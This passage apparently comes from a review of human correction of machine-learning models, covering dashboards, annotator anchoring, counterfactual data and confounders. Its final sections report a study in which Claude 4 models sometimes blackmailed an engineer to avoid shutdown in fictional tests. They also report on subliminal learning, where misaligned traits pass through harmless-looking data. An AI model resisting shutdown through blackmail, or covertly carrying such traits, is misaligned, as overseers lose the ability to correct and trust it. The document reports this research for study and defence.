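Even if the test records stayed fixed, people could fit their edits to them. EXMOS participants saw the test score after each retraining, and the researchers told them to finish with the settings that had scored highest. Suppose an edit makes no real difference but has a 40 per cent chance of scoring above the original by luck. Someone who tries five such edits has a 92 per cent chance of at least one apparent improvement (1 − 0.6⁵), if the results are independent. In practice, people can also build on an edit that raised the score, so later attempts can count as successes because they include the same lucky gain.

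The small dataset makes this worse. If the test set held a fifth of the records, a common choice, it contained about 154 women, and classifying one more of them correctly would count as an improvement. The researchers had also used test accuracy to compare algorithms before choosing the random forest, so the test set was no longer fully independent when the study began.

All the groups could retrain repeatedly, so lucky scores alone don't easily explain why they differed. But a group with more varied options or more persistent members has more chances to find a setting that scores well by chance. Testing on a third set of patients, with the results hidden until the editing was over, would have shown how much of each gain was real, but neither paper reports such a test. Bhattacharya and colleagues do warn that direct control over training data can lead to overfitting and bias without rigorous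 validation by AI experts.

### Who is left out when ranges are cut

Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a user who excludes patients over 80 from the training data. This may raise accuracy for everyone else. But unless the developers also stop the model from being used on patients over 80, it will make predictions for them without having been trained on anyone their age. Koh and Liang's readmission model misclassified many children for a similar reason.

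A limit also removes valid records along with faulty ones. One question in the EXMOS study was about limits of 27.8 and 106 for diastolic blood pressure, which runs from 0 to 122 in the data. The lower limit removes the impossible zeros, but the upper one removes the women with the highest blood pressure, whose readings may well be correct and who may be at particular risk. The dashboard marks values as extreme because they are rare, so it takes medical knowledge to tell an error from an unusual patient.

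Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because there are few such patients. If the limits also apply to the test set, the score excludes these patients entirely. A safer dashboard would show how many patients each limit removes and how the model performs on them afterwards. Six of the 30 people interviewed wanted the dashboard to emphasise changes in sample size, and four suggested that colleagues should approve edits before they take effect.

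### Adding patients instead of removing them

The same research group later tried the opposite approach in *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025), asking 35 healthcare experts to add synthetic records for patient groups with few records in the training data. The dataset was larger, with 4,303 patients and 17 variables. The experts chose which groups needed more records, and a generative model produced them. The experts could then correct or delete implausible records, such as one for a patient with a very low body mass index but very high blood pressure.

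The dashboard measured how well the data represented each group with a simple ratio:

representation rate = records in the group / records in the largest group

Thirty-one of the 35 participants improved the overall rate. Generating records for a small group raises the ratio even if the records are unrealistic, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the model learned more about these patients. When participants requested more records than the group originally had, the existing model's accuracy on the new records tended to fall, and the records contained many outliers.

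Twenty-four participants also raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1 percentage points on average, and nobody lowered it. These 24 had corrected diagnostic measurements more often than the other 11. A program that chose settings automatically, without checking the generated records, raised accuracy from 93 to 93.8 per cent. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that the experts beat the program by 1.3 points, but this seems to cover only the 24 who raised accuracy. If the other 11 stayed at 93 per cent, the average for all 35 was about 94.4 per cent, or 0.6 points above the program's result.

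It is still unclear how much medical expertise contributed. Physicians and people with more experience achieved better representation, but accuracy did not differ significantly by profession or experience. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that more experienced experts were more effective at manual editing in the earlier system, but they give no figures. None of these studies included a comparison group without medical training. The researchers also relied on Prolific's verification and a screening questionnaire for the 35 participants' credentials, rather than checking the credentials themselves.

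*Explanatory Debiasing* recommends a final evaluation on a separate, untouched dataset, which would keep synthetic records out of the test. The final evaluation would also need to exclude patients whose results had already guided the editing, because the paper's dashboard showed the change in accuracy after each retraining.

### From eight columns to larger datasets

The EXMOS results come from adult women in one population, so they don't show that the edited models would work for men or for other populations. The method also suits this dataset unusually well because the eight variables fit on one screen, a nurse understands each one, and retraining is quick enough to repeat several times in 10 minutes.

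The dashboard was already harder to use with 17 variables. Participants wanted to compare several variables at once and to look up particular groups of patients. Some generated more than 50,000 records, which slowed the software and left them with too many to check. Limits on individual variables also can't exclude combinations of values that are plausible separately but impossible together, such as some pairings of age and number of pregnancies.

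Photographs and text don't come with columns like these. To limit the number of photographs showing wolves in snow, someone would first need a detector that marks which photographs contain snow. 801-30B-A3B's developers used detectors this way to find odd patterns in the model's training text. Any mistakes the detector makes affect which examples a person keeps or removes, and a chart of its results won't reveal those mistakes.

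## How reliable people's corrections are

Researchers tested many of the algorithms in this field with simulated users who never make a mistake. The CINCER experiments and Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of methods, for example, used a program in place of a human annotator. Real people run out of time and accept suggestions they should have rejected.

### Simulated and real users

In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) had eighteen volunteers and a simulated user teach classifiers to tell cats from dogs. The volunteers saw one, three, six or nine images at once and had four seconds to respond, however many there were. With one or three images, their classifiers were about as accurate as those taught by the simulated user. With six, their classifiers were less accurate at first but caught up, and with nine they remained less accurate.

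Once the classifier had seen enough examples, it preselected an answer for each image. The software treated unchanged answers as human labels, so when a volunteer ran out of time, the classifier was trained on its own guesses. Showing only the images the classifier was uncertain about helped when there were many to label.

Telling cats from dogs is easy, so most of these mistakes probably came from time pressure. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people the harder task of checking greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. People caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. Only 21 per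 cent of people accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with how companies report emissions from electricity.

Both kinds of mistake matter when people review suspicious labels. Let p be the share of flagged labels that are wrong, c the share of wrong labels that reviewers fix, and o the share of correct labels that they spoil. For N flagged labels,

errors removed − errors added = N · [p · c − (1 − p) · o]

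Northcutt and colleagues had people check 100 flagged labels on handwritten digits, and 15 were wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 10 per cent of the correct labels (an invented figure). If they fix 82 per cent of the wrong ones, they remove about 12 errors and add 8 or 9. If they fix only 31 per cent, they remove about 5 and add just as many as before, so the dataset gets worse. In the audio clips, 275 of 307 flagged labels were wrong, so even reviewers who fix only 31 per cent would remove about 85 errors and add about 3.

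### Anchoring and effort

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested for anchoring when the model chooses the questions. Thirty-six people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the profile, a second also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the profile, the prediction and a chart of the features behind it. When the model was nearly finished, answers matched its predictions 48 per cent of the time in the first group, 56 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third.

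The explanations helped people who had done well in practice trials label more accurately. People who had done badly labeled less accurately with them and accepted wrong predictions more often. Each group had only 12 people, so this is weak evidence. The resulting models did not differ in accuracy.

The same experiment points to another problem with simulated users, which would have labelled every case correctly. The software asked about the cases on which the model was least certain, and these were hard for people too. With the nearly finished model, only 54 to 59 per cent of each group's labels were correct, although there were just two possible answers.

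Newer and larger experiments also show strong anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people per quotation. A majority chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggested labels when people could not see them, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they could. People did not work faster with the suggestions, though they also had to spend time rating them.

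The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so some of the accepted suggestions may have been reasonable. But GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked without its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen them. A developer who tests a corrected model on labels from people who saw its suggestions could miss the errors they accepted.

The effort a correction takes also affects what people correct. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a wrong one. This group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but it also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

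Anchoring also occurs when language models replace the reviewers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a test in which a model corrected 22 per cent of wrong labels when it judged the examples without extra information, and 11 per cent when it saw a record containing the earlier label. The record differed in other ways too, so the label may not account for the whole drop.

A simple safeguard is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label text by attributes of its speaker, revealed the model's answers only after annotators had given theirs. This works for labels, but it can't fully protect people who correct explanations, because they have to see the model's explanation to correct it.

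### Order effects

People might also judge a model by its first few answers. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it, according to *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025). Participants in the 2021 study could not correct the system, so Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments that more closely resemble explanatory interactive learning.

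Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box showing where a supposed AI had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered.

The first experiment tested for order effects within a session. All 359 participants saw the same 40 photographs, and 60 per cent of the boxes were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and for a third it stayed at 60 per cent. Average accuracy in the three groups was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75, in that order.

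The order in which people saw the model's errors had the clearest effect when the model misplaced boxes on difficult photographs. Among people who had seen many errors early, 19 per cent of their own box overlapped the model's wrong one, compared with 24 per cent in both other groups. Early errors therefore made people slightly less willing to follow the model. They seemed unaware of this, since all three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness nearly the same.

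The second experiment tested whether impressions carry over from one session to the next. The 354 participants, in three groups, first saw 40 photographs in which 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The researchers then told them that the model had been updated and showed everyone the same second set, with 60 per cent of the boxes correct. In that session, accuracy was 0.78 in all three groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in their agreement with the model or their ratings of it. For misplaced boxes alone, average accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.70, a difference that may be noise.

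Order effects this small are unlikely to do much harm to the feedback loop. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.88 on easy photographs and 0.62 on difficult ones, so difficulty mattered far more than order. Beck and colleagues also found that whether the first three figures were wrong or correct made no difference to how well people checked the next seven. Developers can still shuffle the examples within a session, which takes almost no effort. However, Pesenti and colleagues did not test explanations made up of training examples, so their result may not apply to data correction.

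### Trust after giving feedback

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people checked 90 images in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed the system was learning from the corrections, while the other only said whether the boxes were right. Everyone saw 18 images with errors, but the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over three rounds, depending on the participant.

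People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it was improving. The effect was modest, with the kind of feedback accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The researchers suspect that having to spend time fixing errors made them more memorable.

The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested these differences separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, using a follow-up with 107 people that reused some of the original data. Neither correcting boxes nor believing that the system was learning significantly affected trust or estimates of the system's accuracy. People who corrected boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. The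 researchers conclude that feedback lowered trust in this kind of task, but the evidence for that comes from the earlier experiment.

They then ran two experiments with text, one with 144 online workers and one with 94 students. A classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and showed the five words that had influenced it most. Participants gave one of three levels of feedback:

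- No feedback: they reviewed the answers, supposedly for quality control by researchers.
- Feedback on decisions: they corrected the classifier's answer and rated the relevance of the five words.
- Feedback on explanations: they also changed the list of words.

In both experiments, the level of feedback had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words. All groups thought the system was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. People who worked with the faces, by contrast, had thought a system with constant accuracy was getting worse.

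Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the feedback was. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means fixing an obvious mistake. Changing a list of five words can feel like teaching the system to think as you do, because there is no single right list. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary subjectivity directly. The text system also explained its answers, while a box around a face is mostly part of the answer. None of the systems really learned from its users, and even the people in the "no feedback" groups judged every passage, so they had as much reason to notice the errors as those who gave feedback on decisions.

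When a feedback loop depends on people finding a model's faults, it is useful if they distrust a bad model. In Ghai and colleagues' study, people who saw explanations rated their trust in a barely trained model at 2.4 out of 5 and in a nearly finished one at 3.0. Trust did not rise like this in the other two groups.

### Three different judgements

Someone who judges a label has to know what the photograph shows. They may miss a wrong label, or change a correct one because the animal looks unusual. Either mistake affects one example, and a second annotator can check it.

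A person's judgment about whether a training example deserves its influence is harder to check. Two photographs may look alike and still affect the model differently, and a person can't see that effect without retraining the model. How much harm a mistake does also depends on how the software uses the answer. In HILDIF, at ten new versions per rating point, a rating that is two points too high adds 20 unwanted examples.

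People who mark irrelevant pixels can know exactly what is wrong and still mark too little or too much. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, CAIPI lost most of its benefit when the marks were half-finished, and real marks can be at least as imprecise. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiments, when the model had misplaced the box around a face, people's final boxes covered only about 69 per cent of the face, though the photographs were heavily blurred. Teso and colleagues warn that mistakes in these corrections can do more harm than wrong labels because each correction carries more information. Marking pixels also takes more effort than labelling.

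People may also want to make a correction that the software doesn't accept. CAIPI and RRR only let a person mark something as irrelevant. But when Ghai and colleagues collected comments on the model's explanations, people asked for a feature to count more or less in 81 comments, and asked to remove, reverse or add one in 28.

No study seems to have had comparable people try all three tasks on the same fault. The text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues come closest, but they compared people's impressions of the system, not the quality of their corrections, and nobody looked at training examples. Researchers could test this directly by planting mislabelled huskies and a snow confounder, giving three groups the same amount of time, and retraining a model on each group's corrections. Until someone does this, we can't say which task people do best, or whether a less reliable kind of correction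 might still improve the model more.

### Logging and undoing corrections

If a reviewer wrongly relabels a photograph of a wolf as a husky, retraining won't fix the mistake, because every later model trained on that dataset will learn from the wrong label. CINCER might even show the mislabeled photograph as a reason to doubt a correct new label.

Marks on pixels can persist in the same way if developers keep them for later training. But RRR stores them separately from the photographs, so developers can disable a bad mark without changing the original data. CAIPI's altered copies are harder to remove unless the software records which correction produced them.

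A log should therefore record the old and new values, who made the change, when, and for which version of the model. It should also record what the person saw, such as a suggested label or a counter-example. Developers could then compare corrections made with and without suggestions to look for anchoring. They can also set an example's weight α to zero instead of erasing it, so that the change is easy to reverse.

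Restoring the old value doesn't repair a model that has already trained on the wrong one. A small classifier can be retrained within seconds, but a large language model may not be fixed until its next training run. Other corrections may also depend on the mistake. If a reviewer relabelled three more photographs because of the mislabelled wolf, undoing the first change leaves those three wrong. Developers can find and recheck them if a log records which examples the reviewer saw.

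## Which faults each route can and cannot fix

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can choose a correction that doesn't suit the fault. If every wolf in the training set stands in snow, checking the labels won't stop the classifier from relying on snow. Most faults fall into six groups:

- Wrong labels: some of the huskies have the label "wolf".
- A defective source: one website supplied thousands of photographs with scrambled labels.
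- A confounder throughout the data: every wolf stands in snow and no husky does.
- Missing cases: the training set contains no puppies.
- A wrong objective: training rewards something the developers don't want, as when OpenAI's reward signal favoured creature metaphors.
- Unwanted generalisation from sound data: each example is fine, but training on them brings out a habit nobody wanted. Rosser and Lee saw this when they retrained OLMo only on coding problems.

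The table compares what each kind of correction can do, assuming the person makes no mistakes.

| Fault | Output correction | Data correction | Explanation correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Can outweigh them but leaves them in the training set | Relabel the examples | Nothing to correct if the model uses the right features |
| Defective source | Treats one symptom at a time | Repair or remove the source, then retrain | May reveal an odd pattern but not where it came from |
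| Confounder throughout | Helps if the corrected cases break the pattern and join the training set | Add or rewrite examples; deleting and reweighting do little | Mark the confounder as irrelevant |
| Missing cases | Helps once the cases come up in use | Add the cases | Cannot supply them |
| Wrong objective | Helps only if the corrections change the objective | Helps only if the objective comes from data, as with a reward model | May hide the fault |
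| Unwanted generalisation | Suppresses the habit where someone tests for it | Add different data or rewrite responses; there is no bad example to delete | Helps only if the explanation reveals the habit |

These groups of faults overlap. A confounder is also a missing case, because if a training set has no huskies in snow, nothing in it trains the model to ignore snow. A defective source usually produces one of the other faults thousands of times, which is why 801-30B-A3B's developers repaired processing stages instead of individual documents.

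### Wolves, huskies and snow in two numbers

A very small classifier shows why deletion can't remove a confounder. Describe each photograph by two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. A wolf in snow is (1, 2) and has the target 1, and a husky on grass is (−1, −2) and has the target −1. The background gets the larger number because a big white area is easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. The classifier computes

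score = w₁ · animal + w₂ · snow

and answers "wolf" if the score is positive. To fit the wolves exactly, the weights must satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

The huskies give the same equation with every sign reversed, so they add no information. Many pairs of weights satisfy the equation, including (1, 0), which uses only the animal, and (0, 0.5), which uses only the snow. If training starts with both weights at zero and moves down the slope of the squared error, every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so training ends at (0.2, 0.4). This is the exact fit with the smallest weights, known as the minimum-norm fit. A husky in snow, (−1, 2), scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the classifier labels it a wolf.

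Deleting photographs changes nothing as long as at least one remains, because every photograph gives the same equation. Reweighting them also changes nothing, because the weights multiply errors that are already zero. An influence function wouldn't produce a useful ranking, because the loss on each photograph has a gradient of zero at this fit, so they all get a score of zero.

Explanation correction fixes this fault. If a person marks the snow as irrelevant and the software sets its weight w₂ to 0, the equation gives w₁ = 1. A penalty of λ · w₂² gives the same answer for any positive λ, because (1, 0) fits every photograph and makes the penalty zero.

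So does adding one correctly labelled husky in snow, which gives a second equation:

−w₁ + 2w₂ = −1

Adding the two equations gives 4w₂ = 0, so the fit is again (1, 0). The husky in snow now scores −1. A wolf on grass would have worked equally well. A user who corrects the classifier's answer on a husky in snow gets the same result, provided the software adds that photograph to the training set.

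Real models have many more features, so one added example may not be enough. Suppose the added husky wears a red collar, which no other animal does, and the collar feature has the value 3. The minimum-norm fit for animal, snow and collar is then about (0.41, 0.30, −0.39). It fits the added husky exactly, but mostly because of the collar. The next husky in snow has no collar, so it scores 0.18 and is classified as a wolf. Adding this second husky to the training data changes the fit to (1, 0, 0), and so would forcing the snow weight to zero.

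### When the explanation is right and the label is wrong

Now suppose the background plays no role and the second number describes the coat, with 0 for ordinary and 1 for unusually dark. Wolves are (1, 0) and huskies are (−1, 0). The training set also contains one dark husky, (−1, 1), with the wrong label "wolf". The exact fit is (1, 2), and a new dark husky scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the classifier calls it a wolf.

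An explanation of this mistake would highlight the animal's coat. Coat colour is a reasonable way to tell wolves from huskies, so the person has nothing to mark as irrelevant. They could forbid the coat weight anyway, but the classifier would lose a useful feature and the wrong label would stay in the dataset for the next model. Relabelling the dark husky gives the fit (1, 0), and the new husky scores −1. Deleting the mislabelled husky and retraining from scratch gives the same fit, so deletion works here even though it failed with the snow.

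After deleting the dark husky, the developers need to retrain the model from scratch. If they continue training from (1, 2) instead, the coat weight stays at 2, because the remaining photographs all have ordinary coats and the model already fits them. Something similar may happen in neural networks. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attempt to remove a rare misleading pattern by training for another 70 passes without the examples that contained it. On all three datasets, the network relied on the pattern about as much as before. An update based on influence functions didn't help either.

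### When deletion and reweighting do help

The two-number classifier fits its training data exactly, and large networks often nearly do. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that giving some examples more weight affects a deep network early in training, but the effect fades once the network can separate the classes. Some forms of regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights, restored part of the effect.

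Reweighting does not always fail in this way. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier studies found this failure in networks only when the networks were trained with losses that shrink exponentially as the model grows more confident, such as the usual logarithmic loss. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) explains how reweighting can still work if training stops before the network fully fits the data.

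Deletion can also weaken a confounder if the training set contains some examples without it. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, but a minority don't. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, first trained a model to rely on the background and then a second one to learn what the first had missed. They used the two models to score how hard each photograph's background and bird were to learn, and kept 10 per cent of the photographs. A network trained in the ordinary way on this selection improved by 11.33 per cent on the hardest group. Selection could not have done this for the wolves, because the training set contained no huskies in snow.

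### Editing examples until the label changes

The photograph of a husky in snow differs from a wolf photograph only in the animal. People can make the same kind of edit to text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65.

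The researchers trained several models on 1,707 reviews, with and without a revised version of each. The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews for BERT and for a simple classifier that adds up word weights. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Training reviews | Word weights, original | Word weights, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
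| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,707 originals and their revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The simple classifier had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. The editors left such words unchanged, so each now appeared with both labels and stopped being useful for prediction. This worked without anyone noticing that the model relied on genre, whereas explanation correction would have required someone to spot "horror" in an explanation and reject it.

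The scores on revised reviews probably overstate how well the method works, because the same editors wrote the training and test revisions. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77 per cent of the time, so a model could learn the editors' habits. Reviews from other sources are a better test. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1 per cent when trained with the revisions and 80.0 per cent when trained with the same number of originals. The revisions helped in 14 of the 15 such comparisons that Kaushik and colleagues made, using five models on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts.

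The results for natural language inference were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that adding the edited sentence pairs was no better than using a similar number of ordinary pairs, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to edits that change only some of the relevant features. If the wolf example has separate features for the animal's head and body, a wolf in snow is (1, 1, 2) and a husky on grass is (−1, −1, −2). An editor turns the wolf into a "husky" by replacing only its head, which gives (−1, 1, 2) with the target −1. The minimum-norm fit is now (1, 0, 0), which gives no weight to the snow, as intended, but also none to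 the body. A husky whose head is behind a tree therefore scores 0, which favors neither class.

Joshi and He found the same effect with real edits. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 1,400 sentence pairs in which editors had changed the label by inserting words. On pairs where the edit had added or removed a negation, the model was right 55 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent after training on ordinary pairs. Models did better on other data when the same number of examples covered more kinds of edit. Training on edited pairs gave better results than training on ordinary ones only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

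Editors can even strengthen a confounder. Many created contradictions by inserting a word such as "not", so the model learned to associate negation with contradiction more strongly. On test sentences that contained a negation but did not contradict each other, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 49.6 per cent.

Software can now write more varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model change more of each review than human editors had, and in some settings the results were more useful for training than the human edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts from the phrases that best predict a label, then has a language model write examples in which the same phrase goes with a different label. This targets known shortcuts directly, but it requires identifying the shortcuts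 first, which the film-review edits did not.

Output corrections can also become training examples of this kind. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user relabels a region of a street image, for instance from "sky" to "building", and the software applies the same correction to similar regions in other images. The researchers report a three- to fourfold reduction in annotation work. However, the software finds similar regions by colour and texture, the superficial cues that the corrections are supposed to discourage the model from using, so a correction to a blue building could spread to real sky.

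### Missing cases and wrong objectives

Gaps in the training data are simple to fix once someone knows what is missing. Koh and Liang's hospital model needed more examples of children, which no change to its explanations could have supplied. Where real examples are scarce, a person can describe the missing cases instead. In FROTE, a system reviewed by Teso and colleagues, a user edits a rule such as "approve the loan if the salary is above 50,000" and the software generates synthetic training examples that follow it, so any mistake in the rule carries over to the examples.

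A model's training objective can be wrong even when its training data is perfect. Suppose a farmer wants an alarm whenever a wolf comes near the sheep. Missing a wolf is much worse than a false alarm, but ordinary training counts both mistakes equally. Giving wolf examples ten times the weight changes the objective, though in a large network the effect may fade, as Byrd and Lipton describe. It may be easier to leave the model unchanged and sound the alarm at a lower score, say −0.5 instead of 0.

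When a chatbot's objective comes from a reward model, correcting the data can change the objective itself, as it did when Movva and colleagues swapped labels in the LMArena data. Counterfactual examples can also help. CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), trains a reward model on responses that software has altered, either in qualities that should affect the reward or in qualities that shouldn't. It needs several calls to a language model for every original example, which would be expensive for a very large dataset.

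If developers wrote the reward themselves, cleaning the examples won't correct it. They have to change the reward itself, as OpenAI did.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Data correction normally depends on someone recognising a bad example, which isn't always possible. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

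Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, and another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, which a reviewer would have expected to make students choose dolphins less often. The effect varied by animal, and for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance.

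Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student that starts from the same model can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers undid the student's shift in this one direction, more than half of the preference disappeared. A different model represents owls with a different direction, so training it on the same numbers usually doesn't give it the preference.

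The danger may be limited in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect occurs when developers fine-tune a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory, and disappears when they train all the parameters. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one of the paper's tests, a student named the wolf 50 per cent of the time with the prompt from its training and 13 per cent with no prompt. But Cloud and colleagues also saw subliminal learning through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. And *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the trait fades only slowly when each student teaches the next.

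Influence scores don't depend on an example's apparent subject, so they might find examples that a reader can't identify. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models with three animals each. They ranked the number sequences by influence, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared how often each named the animal. They divided the difference by the effect of training on all the data, so a score of 1 means that the two students differ by as much as training on all the data changes the model.

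EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when ranking single tokens, but its score for ranking whole sequences was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences. Someone must also suspect a behaviour, such as the model's preference for dogs, before they can use influence scores to trace it.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait in the parameters instead. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how each changes the parameters. A trait of the teacher should cause about the same change every time, while the change from learning a skill depends on the task. In the simplest case, the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance. If three datasets move the model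 by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in one direction, the result is 1/0.005 = 200. If they move it by 0, 5 and 10 in another direction, the result is 5/16.7, or about 0.3.

The researchers then exaggerate the most consistent direction until the model starts mentioning the trait in unrelated conversations. Once they have identified the trait, they can remove that direction from the student. Doing so suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss in task performance. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to judge whether it corresponds to an unwanted trait.

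When developers know which model generated their data, Gisler and colleagues suggest testing that model directly for unwanted traits. If it has any, the developers can replace everything it wrote without having to find the responsible sentences.

### Repairing only the case in the test

Even when developers correctly identify a gap in the data, examples that fill it too literally may fix little else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this behaviour came mostly from cases missing from the training data, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its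 own and used tools such as email.

To add the missing cases, the researchers generated scenarios much like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then trained it on new responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1 per cent.

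But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. This training is risky because it makes the test less useful for detecting the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

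A different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so the assistant never has to resist a temptation. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of the 85 million, and the model also did better in the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to teaching the reasons for good behaviour along with the behaviour. The quality of the responses also mattered. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, far worse than with the best test-like data, so the advice format can't have been enough on its own. It would be useful to know how models trained on test-like scenarios would do in the audits after the same rewriting.

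Data that looked even less like the tests also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the tests improved somewhat faster than it did without the descriptions.

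A reviewer would not have found the missing training data through influence scores for the blackmail, because that data didn't exist yet. Someone had to work out what the training lacked, then test the repair on situations unlike those that had revealed the fault. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. Developers have to correct the reward in those environments.
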